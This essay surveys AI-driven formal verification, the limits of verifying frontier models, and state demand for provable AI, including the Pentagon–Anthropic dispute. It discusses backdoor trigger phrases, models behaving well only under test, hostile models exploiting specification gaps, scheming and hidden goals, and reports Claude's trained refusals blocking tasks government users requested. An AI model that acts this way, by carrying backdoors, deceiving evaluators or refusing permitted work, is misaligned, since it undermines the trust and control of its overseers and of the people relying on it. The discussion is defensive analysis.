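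Computing cost is a better measure, and we can estimate it roughly from a proof in mathematics. Anthropic reports that a team of agents wrote a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a little under two weeks, producing about six billion tokens (words or parts of words). At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the output would cost $150,000. That is less than the seL4 project spent on one person-year, although it excludes the cost of the text the agents read and the salaries of the people who built the system.

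In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook calculates a much bigger saving. He estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to put OpenAI's 166-page paper on the equations of fluid flow into a form that a proof checker accepts. OpenAI took 17 hours, and Cook concludes that the cost has fallen by four orders of magnitude. But 17 hours is the elapsed time, however many machines OpenAI was running at once, so it is a better measure of speed than of cost.

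### What a buyer still has to check

A model that writes proofs may make up steps, and the company selling the proofs wants the customer to trust them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that made-up steps are harmless here because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. A ministry can also recheck a proof years later without access to the model that wrote it.

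A dishonest or careless author can still mislead the buyer in ways that the checker alone will not catch. The author might prove an easier theorem than the one the buyer wanted, or add an axiom, a statement accepted without proof, that amounts to assuming the conclusion. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic therefore used a separate program to confirm that its theorem was the same as the one in Lean's public mathematics library and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. An author could also exploit a bug in the checker. Programmers have written several independent checkers for Lean, and according to a presentation by the Lean project (Lean, 2026), a disagreement between two of them reveals bugs that one checker would miss.

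People must still review the two ends of the proof, which Klein's account of seL4 identifies as the specification at the top and the model of the machine or programming language at the bottom. The checker verifies everything in between. For Signal, the two ends came to about 26,000 lines, with about 250 lines of proof for every line that someone had to trust. This greatly reduces how much people must review, but 26,000 lines is still three times the length of seL4's C code, and a mistake in them can result in a valid proof of the wrong thing.

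Even a short specification can mislead. de Moura, who created Lean, describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib into Lean and proved that for any data smaller than a gigabyte, and at every compression level,

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

Users care most about this property, but a program that simply returned every file unchanged could satisfy the same equation. The translated program also passed zlib's ordinary tests, which give some evidence that it does more than return files unchanged.

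The risk is greater when the AI writes the specification and the model as well as the proof. In September 2026, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code used a couple of short prompts to have a model turn one of the company's software kits into Lean, and obtained 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, call this an excellent way to find bugs, but argue that such a run does not yet show whether the code is correct. They think the bottleneck is now writing specifications and choosing assumptions. Their employer sells this kind of expertise, but their view is supported by SHOLIS, where proofs about the specification found three times as many faults as proofs of the code.

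Models of machines are also incomplete. Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries do not cover programs that run several threads at once, libraries that a program loads while it is running, or hardware faults. The proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. Most desktop computers and servers use x86, and the proofs do not cover the same libraries compiled for x86, because compiling them for a different processor produces a different program. Zellic, a security company, is working on proofs for x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux, which AI models produced with guidance from human experts, and notes that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V.

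### Who paid for the cheaper proofs

AI companies paid for the largest of these projects, and investors and a charity are now funding others. *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (Kim, 2026) reports that &Truth, founded in early 2026, raised almost four times the value of the SMACCM contract in its first round. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes Signal Shot, a program in which the Beneficial AI Foundation is paying for a Lean proof of Signal's software.

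The AI companies all depend on older proof assistants. Rocq came from INRIA, the French public institute where Leroy built CompCert, and Isabelle came from the universities of Cambridge and Munich. Lean is a partial exception. De Moura started it at Microsoft in 2013, but he worked on its mathematics library with Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University. Public research money therefore paid for much of what the AI companies use, though many of them now prefer Lean.

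The first premise, that defense money created these techniques or brought them to maturity, holds only for the middle of this history. Civilian money came before HACMS, and companies funded the recent work that made proofs cheaper. DARPA's work in between may have persuaded others to invest, but nothing in the AI projects suggests that making proofs cheaper required defense funding.

Cheaper proof also weakens the case for subsidizing proofs themselves. Honeywell expected an A1 rating to enlarge its market by at most 5%, too little to cover the formal work on LOCK, which added roughly 22% to labor. If AI made that work five times cheaper, it would add only about 4.4%, and the rating might pay for itself. A supplier would still lose money if evaluation took five years or if procurement officers waived the requirement for the rating.

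The case for state funding is stronger where the benefit is spread too widely for one company to recover its costs, as with models of programming languages and processors. Klein points out that once experts have validated his project's model of C, certifiers could reuse it for many products. A validated model of a processor should be just as reusable, including by competitors. The same is true of precise public specifications, like the one DARPA's SafeDocs program helped produce for PDF files. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor adds two candidates for state funding: tools that fit into programmers' ordinary work, which DARPA's PROVERS program already funds, and benchmarks for writing specifications and proofs. Companies also supply some of these shared resources. &Truth, for instance, plans to release its basic libraries as open source, but it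 could change its mind if investors wanted something more profitable.

A ministry will probably also have to pay to verify the software in its own weapons. The AI companies chose open-source software that anyone can inspect and millions of people use. The code in a military drone is secret, often runs in several concurrent threads, and may run on an old processor that nobody has modeled. AI could still make the proofs cheap, but only the military service that operates the drone can say what its software is supposed to do.

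## Which properties of frontier AI could be verified

AI has made proofs much cheaper, but every proof needs a specification, and a general-purpose model does many things that nobody knows how to specify. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, a researcher at Galois distinguishes software that is difficult to verify from software that is merely expensive to verify. A verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, would be expensive but not difficult, because people know what a compiler should do and have already verified one. A verified web browser would be difficult, because nobody can state precisely what a browser is. The most successful specifications use fairly simple mathematics, clearly define the system's boundaries, have the agreement of its designers and users, and change little when the system changes.

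A ministry buying frontier AI could ask for evidence about the ordinary software around the model, the model's individual outputs, its error rate on a defined task, or its general behavior. The specification gets harder to write in roughly that order.

| Subject | Example requirement | Specification | Evidence available now | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software around the model | An agent sends at most 10 megabytes a day out of the network | A limit that holds in every possible run | Machine-checked proof | Isolation in HACMS |
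| Individual outputs | Every software patch comes with a proof | A contract for each patch | A proof the buyer can recheck | LOCK, whose customers received its proofs |
| Error rate on a task | The model misses at most 1 in 10,000 reports of a critical fault | A rate over a described set of inputs | Statistical tests | Reliability targets and learning assurance in aviation |
| General conduct | The model never deceives its operators | None that people agree on | Red-team attacks, expert judgment, safety cases | The Orange Book's definition of "secure" |

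### The software around the model

Suppose the ministry runs a model as an agent on a sensitive network. *AI Security Priorities* suggests a verified limit on how much data such an agent can upload. The specification fits on one line:

for every run and every day, bytes sent out ≤ 10,000,000.

A proof about the network software would hold for any program behind it, because nothing in the proof refers to the model. In the same way, seL4's theorem held for whatever ran in the helicopter's camera partition. The ministry could therefore install a more capable model without a new proof.

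This limit would protect the model itself very well against theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 274 years to copy out at 10 megabytes a day. But a password might take up only 20 bytes, so to protect passwords the ministry would also have to control what the agent can read.

The same agenda proposes verified logs, which would guarantee that an audit trail is complete and unaltered. It also proposes limits on how fast information can pass between agents that share a machine. This is the old problem of covert channels, and seL4's proofs still do not cover timing channels.

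The program that runs the model also has a clear specification, which is unusual for such a large piece of software. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, points out that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, computes its next token as a well-defined function of its weights and the preceding tokens. If w stands for the weights, t for one user's text so far and f for that function, the serving software should satisfy

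served(w, t) = f(w, t), whatever other requests the server is handling.

The condition about other requests matters because fast servers process many users' requests together and reuse stored computations when two requests begin with the same text. A mistake in this process could show one user another user's data. Donaldson's project, Keystone, aims to prove that an optimized server still computes the simple function.

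Because of rounding, the equation may not hold exactly. In the usual 64-bit floating-point format, adding 10¹⁶, 1 and −10¹⁶ in that order gives 0, but adding the two large numbers first gives 1. Optimized software often changes the order of its sums, so the specification has to allow a small error and set a limit on it. The code also runs on graphics processors, where thousands of threads run at once and two may access the same memory in the wrong order. Donaldson previously built a tool to prove the absence of such faults, but Claude's proofs about open-source libraries did not cover multithreaded programs.

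Even a perfect proof that the server is correct would not show that the model's weights are good, because the verified server would deliver any bad advice the model gave unchanged.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that supports high-risk research, funds Keystone. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers £20 million for security-critical components with machine-checked proofs, and lists the software that runs AI models among the targets. ARIA plans to give three to six teams about £2.5–3.5 million each. The teams work in eight-week cycles: six weeks to build and verify a component, one for a red team to attack it, and one to review the results and choose the next target. The red team can watch the whole development process, much as the red team in HACMS could.

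ARIA limits its claim to attacks carried out only by sending data to a machine. It excludes tricking employees, faulty configuration, compromised suppliers and physical leaks such as electrical emissions, and estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost. By that estimate, even complete success would not prevent most of the damage. A keynote abstract for the seL4 Summit says that a whole system can remain unpredictable even when every component behaves exactly as proved.

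### Knowing which model is running

A buyer who has tested one model needs to know that the supplier has not replaced it with a cheaper one. One solution is a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of a processor that produces a cryptographic statement of what code it is running, so an outside party can confirm that a particular model produced a particular answer. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI while it runs, rates this as feasible in the near term. Cloud companies already sell the hardware, and the survey estimates that suppliers could meet a legal requirement within two or three years. But it notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented offering such a service.

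Cryptography can check the computation itself. Earlier protocols took minutes to prove that a large model had produced an answer, which is too slow for ordinary use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the time to milliseconds. It relies on the observation that two models whose outputs differ enough must also differ in their internal activations, the numbers passed between layers. The argument is therefore partly statistical, and it assumes that the original model was correctly trained. Another protocol in the paper uses two servers and works only if at least one of them is honest.

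These methods verify a model's identity rather than its quality. They would still be useful to a ministry, because without them the model answering its queries may not be the one its evidence describes.

### Outputs that come with a proof

A ministry that uses AI to repair a drone's software could reject any patch that comes without a proof that each routine meets its contract, a formal specification of what the routine must do. The ministry would run its own proof checker, so the result would not depend on the model being reliable.

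ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, which measured how often off-the-shelf language models could write a program and its proof from the specification alone. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust with the Verus checker, and 27% in Lean. Dafny's rate is probably higher partly because its built-in verifier finds many proof steps by itself. The rates are likely out of date, since Donaldson describes the leading models of late 2025 as a step change in formal proof.

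A failure rate of 18% or even 73% is less alarming here than it would be for an autopilot, because a failed attempt produces no patch and the buyer can try again or ask a person. Flawed patches that pass verification are more serious. A hostile model could write code that meets the specification but exploits something it leaves out, such as a routine's running time, which might reveal a secret key. Donaldson therefore recommends special care when AI writes the specification as well as the proof, and suggests testing specifications with random inputs.

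Translating old software into a safer language avoids some of this work, because the old program can serve as the specification. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use the example of translating C into Rust. For every permitted input x, the translator must show that

new(x) = old(x),

and that the new program is free of certain kinds of vulnerability. The two requirements conflict wherever the old program is itself vulnerable, so someone has to decide which of its behaviors were intended. A ministry with forty-year-old code and no documentation may find this the hardest part of the job.

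Most tasks people give a language model have no formal specification to check the output against. A proof checker can assess a patch or a mathematical argument, but not a summary of an intelligence report.

### Error rates on a defined task

For a summary, or a warning, the ministry can ask for a low rate of mistakes. Suppose a model reads maintenance reports and flags any that describe a critical fault in an aircraft. The requirement might be

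P(the model misses the fault) ≤ 1/10,000,

for reports drawn from a stated fleet, language and period. By the bound used for avionics, the ministry would need 30,000 independent reports of critical faults, without a single miss, to establish this with 95% confidence. An air force may not have that many.

Bounds on failure rates from testing are easy to overstate. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of completing the test, and the 95% bound is three failures per million miles. Even a correct bound can stop holding when conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may start driving more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them.

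An enemy changes the inputs on purpose. Suppose someone trained the model to ignore any fault reported with a particular unusual phrase. If none of the 30,000 test reports contains the phrase, the model may pass them all, and the enemy can then add the phrase to every report that matters. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research showing that such a backdoor can be cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who doesn't know the trigger. A model that could recognize a test might also behave well only while being tested.

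Statistical evidence therefore suits tasks where the inputs are stable and nobody is trying to cause a mistake, so it fits maintenance reports better than battlefield targets. As in avionics, each new model version also needs a new test. Suppliers of frontier models release new versions often, so the ministry would have to keep buying the old version or keep paying for tests.

### Honesty and harmlessness

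Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. The same recommended dose of a common painkiller could help one person and endanger another who has liver disease, so a specification of "harmful" would need to cover facts about the user that may not appear in the conversation. People also disagree about borderline cases.

One could instead require that the model never give advice it believes to be harmful, but no one has a reliable way to verify this. Although the requirement seems easier to check because it depends only on the model, it would require reading the model's beliefs from its weights and activations. Requiring honesty has the same problem, since a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it to be false.

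The usual workaround is to use a substitute that is easier to measure, such as the number of users who complain. But a model optimized to reduce complaints might learn to give advice whose harm appears only months later. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Defense officials faced a similar problem when they tried to define "secure". The Orange Book's two exact rules made military email almost unusable and still let some secrets leak. An exact definition of "harmless" could likewise forbid much useful advice and still miss some harm.

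### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal for proving such properties is "guaranteed safe AI", by Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces evidence that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

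Take an AI that schedules the generators on a power grid. The world model would contain the equations for the power lines and a range of possible weather and demand. The specification could be that no line carries more than its rated load. Before anyone carries out a schedule s, the verifier must show that

for every world model M in the set, P(s overloads a line in M) ≤ p,

where p is a level of risk that society has agreed to accept. If the verifier fails, a simpler backup controller takes over. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier checks its schedule and not its weights. This avoids the main difficulty of the neural-network verifiers, which struggle with large networks.

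Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide.

| Part | Bottom of the scale | An intermediate level | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
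| Verifier (0–10) | No numerical guarantee | Automated searches for failures | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

seL4's integrity proof comes close to the top of the first scale, since it holds whatever the programs on the kernel do, although it assumes that the hardware behaves as modeled. Its specification is only intermediate. HACMS needed so little knowledge of the world because it asked only who could change what inside a computer. A guarantee about harm to people cannot avoid the world in this way.

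The case for the proposal rests on four premises:

1. Tests alone cannot provide enough assurance for very capable AI.
2. People can model the relevant part of the world well enough.
3. They can write down which outcomes are acceptable.
4. A verifier can establish the guarantee at a reasonable cost.

The limits of statistical testing support the first premise well, at least where failures would be catastrophic. The fourth has become more plausible since 2024 because proofs now take less effort to produce. Most of the disagreement is about the second and third premises.

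#### Can anyone model the world well enough?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, the main critique of guaranteed safe AI, contrasts the proposal with the methods structural engineers use to calculate the forces on a bridge. Those methods estimate tolerances, while supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope for far stronger guarantees about far messier situations. The paper notes that nobody has proved even that a drone cannot crash or cause harm in the real world. The proofs about the HACMS helicopter are not a counterexample, because they covered its software but not physical conditions such as wind.

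Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The formula is sound, but the guarantee it gives weakens quickly over time. For an AI that acts once a second, if ε is one in a million, the guarantee is about 92% for a day and 7% for a month. This is one reason to verify an AI only for a limited period and then require a new check, as the proposal suggests. The formula also leaves open how to determine ε.

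Human behavior is especially hard to predict, so the proposal requires safety for every behavior in a given set instead of predicting which one will occur. A self-driving car, for instance, might have to stay safe whether a pedestrian waits, walks or runs. Engineers already use this conservative method, but larger sets can restrict the system more. If the set includes pedestrians who throw themselves in front of the car, the only safe plan may be to stay parked.

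A more philosophical reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This inference seems hasty because an attacker needs to predict the results of one plan, whereas a verifier has to cover everything that could go wrong with any plan it approves. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that no person could audit.

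The last reply is stronger. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. But this only supports writing the assumptions down, which an assurance case also does, without the promise of a proof.

In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a collaborator of Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the proposal, argues that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified. Engineers already do this with software. No tool can determine the correctness of every program, so they write programs that their tools can handle. HACMS did the same by keeping the channels between partitions narrow. This approach works well for things people build, such as a grid or a factory, but much less well for an economy or a war.

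Later research has made some progress with models learned from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to methods that learn a simplified model of an environment and measure how far it departs from the original, which would be one way to estimate something like ε. But *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions do not make a world model safe. An error in what the system observes or remembers can lead to a bad decision, and the system may then learn from the result and keep the error.

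#### Can anyone write the specification?

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications for general-purpose assistants are a serious problem, but point out that most other approaches share it, since anyone who trains a model to be harmless must also choose something to train it on. However, a rough specification may be good enough to improve a model's average behavior, while a proof based on the same specification would give false confidence.

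They also expect AI to help, for example by finding cases where two proposed specifications give different answers, so that people can choose between them. Learning the specification entirely from human behavior is less promising, because in most settings even unlimited data would fit several accounts of what people want, and the learned account is usually another network that no one can read.

A whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can define in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, but "the car does not hit anyone" is a fairly clear requirement for a self-driving car. Dalrymple and colleagues also list narrow guarantees that would be valuable on their own, such as DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area. These guarantees don't require a general definition of harm, although the one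 for DNA synthesizers still requires a list of pathogens.

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a developer of the testing library Hypothesis, attributes the difficulty of verification to the gaps between the properties people care about, the specification, the implementation and reality. A proof shows only that the implementation meets the specification. Hypothesis skips the specification and tests programs directly against properties, which takes less effort but gives weaker guarantees.

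### What ARIA and DARPA fund

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* is the largest state program based on these ideas. Its page lists a budget of £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

By May 2026 the plan had changed. Ammann, who directs the program and co-wrote the 2024 proposal, gives two reasons in *Safeguarded AI*. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training its own models into tools for proof. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the program turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann cites HACMS as evidence that this can work.

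The program still funds research on modeling systems that mix software, physics and neural networks, and still hopes to apply it to power grids and clinical trials. But its near-term goals are now verified components with exact specifications, which a buyer with a deadline would probably also choose.

American officials are exploring a similar division of labor. In August 2026, a workshop at a US national laboratory considered whether formal methods could guarantee boundaries around AI agents, whose behavior is unpredictable (Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) set out the agenda). The National Academies were more cautious in 2025, declining to recommend how to use AI in high-assurance systems because the technology was changing too fast for solid, specific advice.

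DARPA has spread its bets over several programs, three of which Mills and colleagues describe:

- Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) develops algorithms that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. The rules give engineers something they can read and check.
- Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments (SAFRON) looks for ways to ensure that robots controlled by large general-purpose models do what soldiers direct them to do.
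- Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) assembles red teams to attack the AI in new military systems.

Two other programs continue these lines of work. AI Quantified seeks mathematical guarantees about what a model can do, and CLARA combines machine learning with automated reasoning.

SABER is closest to HACMS in method because it hires attackers, but HACMS also had a kernel whose isolation could be proved. For a robot that follows spoken orders, "does what the soldier directed" is hard to specify. An order to clear a road, for example, could mean moving the rubble or the people. In September 2025, Mills and colleagues still described the security of large neural networks as something DARPA was exploring, but presented its tools for conventional software as ready for the Army to use.

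### Safety cases from the laboratories

Frontier AI developers have begun to write their own safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) shows where a proof could fit in such a case. Formal verification can support a claim that a model stays inside its container, if the developer also shows that the running system matches the verified design. Where data are lacking, the case may have to rely on structured expert judgment. A claim that a model has no hidden goals depends much more on judgment and experiments than on proof.

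The institutions behind these cases are very different from those in aviation. DO-178C sets the objectives before a project begins, and an authority can stop the aircraft from flying. An AI laboratory largely chooses its own claims and evidence. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a 2026 survey of 111 national security experts found that the US government lacks the ability to verify frontier laboratories' claims.

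A defense contractor that builds a laboratory's model into a robot would need to make a safety case for the robot, and would like to reuse the laboratory's case for the model, as engineers do with other purchased components. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines this situation using a fictional company, RobotCorp, and Google DeepMind's real argument about scheming, which is when a model secretly pursues its own goals. RobotCorp can add safeguards where the argument is weak, but only if it understands the argument well enough to find those places. A contractor that has always bought certified components may have nobody who can do this.

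## Whether state demand could pay for verifiable frontier AI

Engineers could build verified software around an AI model today, but a company will do so only if it expects to profit. A supplier should invest in a verifiable product if

q × P > F + L.

P is the extra revenue from every buyer who would pay more for the verifiable version. The probability of receiving that revenue is q, which is lower if the technique might fail or buyers might change their minds. F is the fixed cost of developing, proving and evaluating the product. L is the revenue lost because the product comes out late or does less than its rivals. For Honeywell's A1 computer, P was too small. Digital's security kernel for the VAX also had a large L, because the hardware was nearly obsolete by the time customers could test it.

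The following figures are invented to illustrate two cases.

| $ million | Verified gateway | Redesigned frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue from the state | 20 | 200 |
| Extra revenue from other buyers | 10 | 600 |
| Chance of receiving it (q) | 50% | 25% |
| Expected extra revenue | 15 | 200 |
| Fixed cost (F) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Revenue lost (L) | 1 | 3,000 |
| Expected result | Gain of 4 | Loss of 3,800 |

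The gateway limits what an AI agent can send out of a military network. Proving its 20,000 lines of code costs $8 million at $400 a line, a price from before AI wrote proofs, and evaluation costs another $2 million. The state pays 10% extra on a $200 million contract, the size of the one Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company would expect a small profit from building the gateway. If q fell from 50% to 30%, it would expect to lose $2 million. It would also expect a loss if the state were the only buyer, unless AI halved the cost of the proof.

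In the second case, a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue redesigns its model so that engineers can put much tighter limits on its behavior. Nobody knows how to do this, so a 25% chance of success is generous. The state doubles its payment on a $200 million contract and other customers pay 2% more, but the delay and lower capability cost the developer a tenth of a year's revenue. For the project to break even, the state would have to offer $15.4 billion in extra revenue, 77 times the contract's value.

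Most of the second developer's loss comes from competition. If every developer had to meet the same requirement, customers could not switch to a faster rival, and L would be much smaller. But the requirement would have to cover foreign developers as well.

### Five conditions for state demand to work

The projects in which state demand did produce verified software had several advantages that raised P or q, or reduced L.

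| Condition | In the past | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The state is a large part of the market | Britain's defense ministry paid for all of SHOLIS, but SCOMP sold fewer than 30 units | Small for general-purpose models, large for systems made only for the military |
| The specification is stable | Limits for landing a helicopter, rules for isolating programs | Possible for the software around a model, but not for its general conduct |
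| The verified part is separable | seL4 ran underneath unverified camera software | Gateways and logs are separable, but traits trained into a model are not |
| The supplier cannot walk away | Few other customers want software for a warship | Developers have many commercial customers |
| An evaluator can judge the result | Proof checkers could, and the NSA's evaluators could, slowly | Proof checkers can judge code, but nobody can reliably judge a model's honesty |

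The Pentagon has more influence over AI companies than its own purchases suggest. When it excluded Anthropic from its supply chain in March 2026, it stopped other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on military work. Anthropic presented evidence that canceled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Requiring those contractors to put AI agents behind verified gateways could create far more sales of gateways than the Pentagon's own orders.

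Specifications are less stable where the government deals with whole models. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" in which the White House intervenes case by case without clear rules. Developers therefore can't know what requirements to design for. The output limit on the gateway, by contrast, could stay the same through many generations of models.

A developer with enough other customers can refuse a state buyer's conditions. Anthropic refused one, although that condition had nothing to do with proof.

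### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026, the Pentagon adopted a strategy that requires standard "any lawful use" language in its contracts for AI services (Defense One, 2026). Anthropic wanted to prohibit the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The department then canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, but required the company to keep supplying it for up to six months.

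Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies needed for national defense. He was thus considering compelling Anthropic to supply Claude shortly before he declared Claude a risk. Anthropic's lawyer later argued that the government could simply decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

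The D.C. Circuit's appeals ruling of September 25, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), sets out the government's reasons. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation that was already under way. The department was therefore unsure whether Claude would work when needed. A commander has good reason to worry about this, since a refusal during an operation could get people killed.

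The court ruled two to one for the government. The statute covers the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use, and the majority found ample support for the department's conclusion that Claude posed such a risk. The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim that the department had retaliated against it for its political views, finding that the department had acted because the company refused an essential contract term. It held that balancing the competing risks was a matter for the president and the secretary (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

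In August, a federal judge in California had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a parallel designation under a different law, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, and noted that the department had continued to negotiate with the company immediately after calling it a threat. Lawfare, a national security law publication, accepted that Claude raised real concerns about vendor reliability but argued that the designation went beyond the statute. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, which was still open in November.

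The Pentagon was partly asking for reliability, in the sense that a tool would do what its operators asked. An exact account of what Claude would refuse might have settled part of the dispute. But nobody can write one, because the refusals come from training, not from a separate component that someone can inspect. The Pentagon therefore had to rely on contract terms and, when those failed, on exclusion.

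The Pentagon's position also resembles the HACMS engineers' decision to let an authorized user give any command. A verified gateway is compatible with "any lawful use" if the military sets its limits, but not if the supplier sets limits that the military can't change, even if the supplier has proved that the gateway enforces them. A state may therefore pay for proof that AI systems obey its rules without paying for limits on how it can use them. This may be acceptable to someone who mainly fears accidents or foreign hackers, but it offers little to someone who fears misuse by governments.

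The ruling could also discourage investment. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026) argues that the ruling broadens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors more uncertain. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, had supported Anthropic in court, so it is not a neutral observer. But a supplier that thinks it could lose all its military business in a dispute over contract terms should use a lower q for any product it develops mainly for the military.

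### Rules on speed and early access

The "any lawful use" clause was part of a wider effort to adopt AI faster. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes three memoranda of January 9 that set a "wartime-speed" agenda. One created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI (GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*).

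Officials believe that the side that adopts AI faster will win. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era" and that the department would keep pace with the AI industry. The history of certification partly supports this view, since a secure computer in the 1980s could be out of date by the time an evaluator approved it. Slow review would probably be a bigger problem for AI models, which developers now replace within months.

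But it is hard for a supplier to rely on any requirement for proof when the board can waive it. The Ada mandate could also be waived, but each program had to apply for its own waiver. The board cannot waive a statute, so suppliers of verified products would need Congress to write the requirement into law.

The January strategy does set one condition on the content of models, barring those with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses". The Pentagon is thus already demanding a kind of honesty, one of the properties that nobody knows how to specify or verify. Suppliers can offer test results and promises, but they cannot prove that their models comply.

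The White House has concentrated on what dangerous models can do. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA, the agency that graded computers under the Orange Book, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing, on the grounds that burdensome regulation would stifle innovation.

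The order aims to let government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure find and repair weaknesses before criminals have the same model. Michael, who urged speed for the military, also told companies to be careful about the "weaponization potential" of models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026). Michael's two positions are consistent if the danger comes mainly from outsiders, but neither creates demand for evidence that a model is reliable.

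In practice the program may be less voluntary than the order says. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the program had become a system of compulsory approval, because the administration had ended public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

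Early access could still create demand for proof. Suppose a tenth of the second developer's revenue depends on its newest model. A 30-day delay would then cost it about $250 million, more than the state's extra payment in that example. If the government promised a shorter review to developers who proved, for example, that their servers limit how quickly anyone can copy out a model's weights, many might find the proof worth paying for. Airliner manufacturers similarly accept the cost of certification because they cannot sell their aircraft without it. However, the order does not offer a shorter review in exchange for proof, and developers would need to know the criteria before they started work.

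### Research grants and ARIA's change of plan

Britain's ARIA has tested how far grants can influence frontier AI through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally intended to give £18 million to a nonprofit that would train AI to work under mathematical guarantees, and planned to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals. It later moved the £18 million into proof tools.

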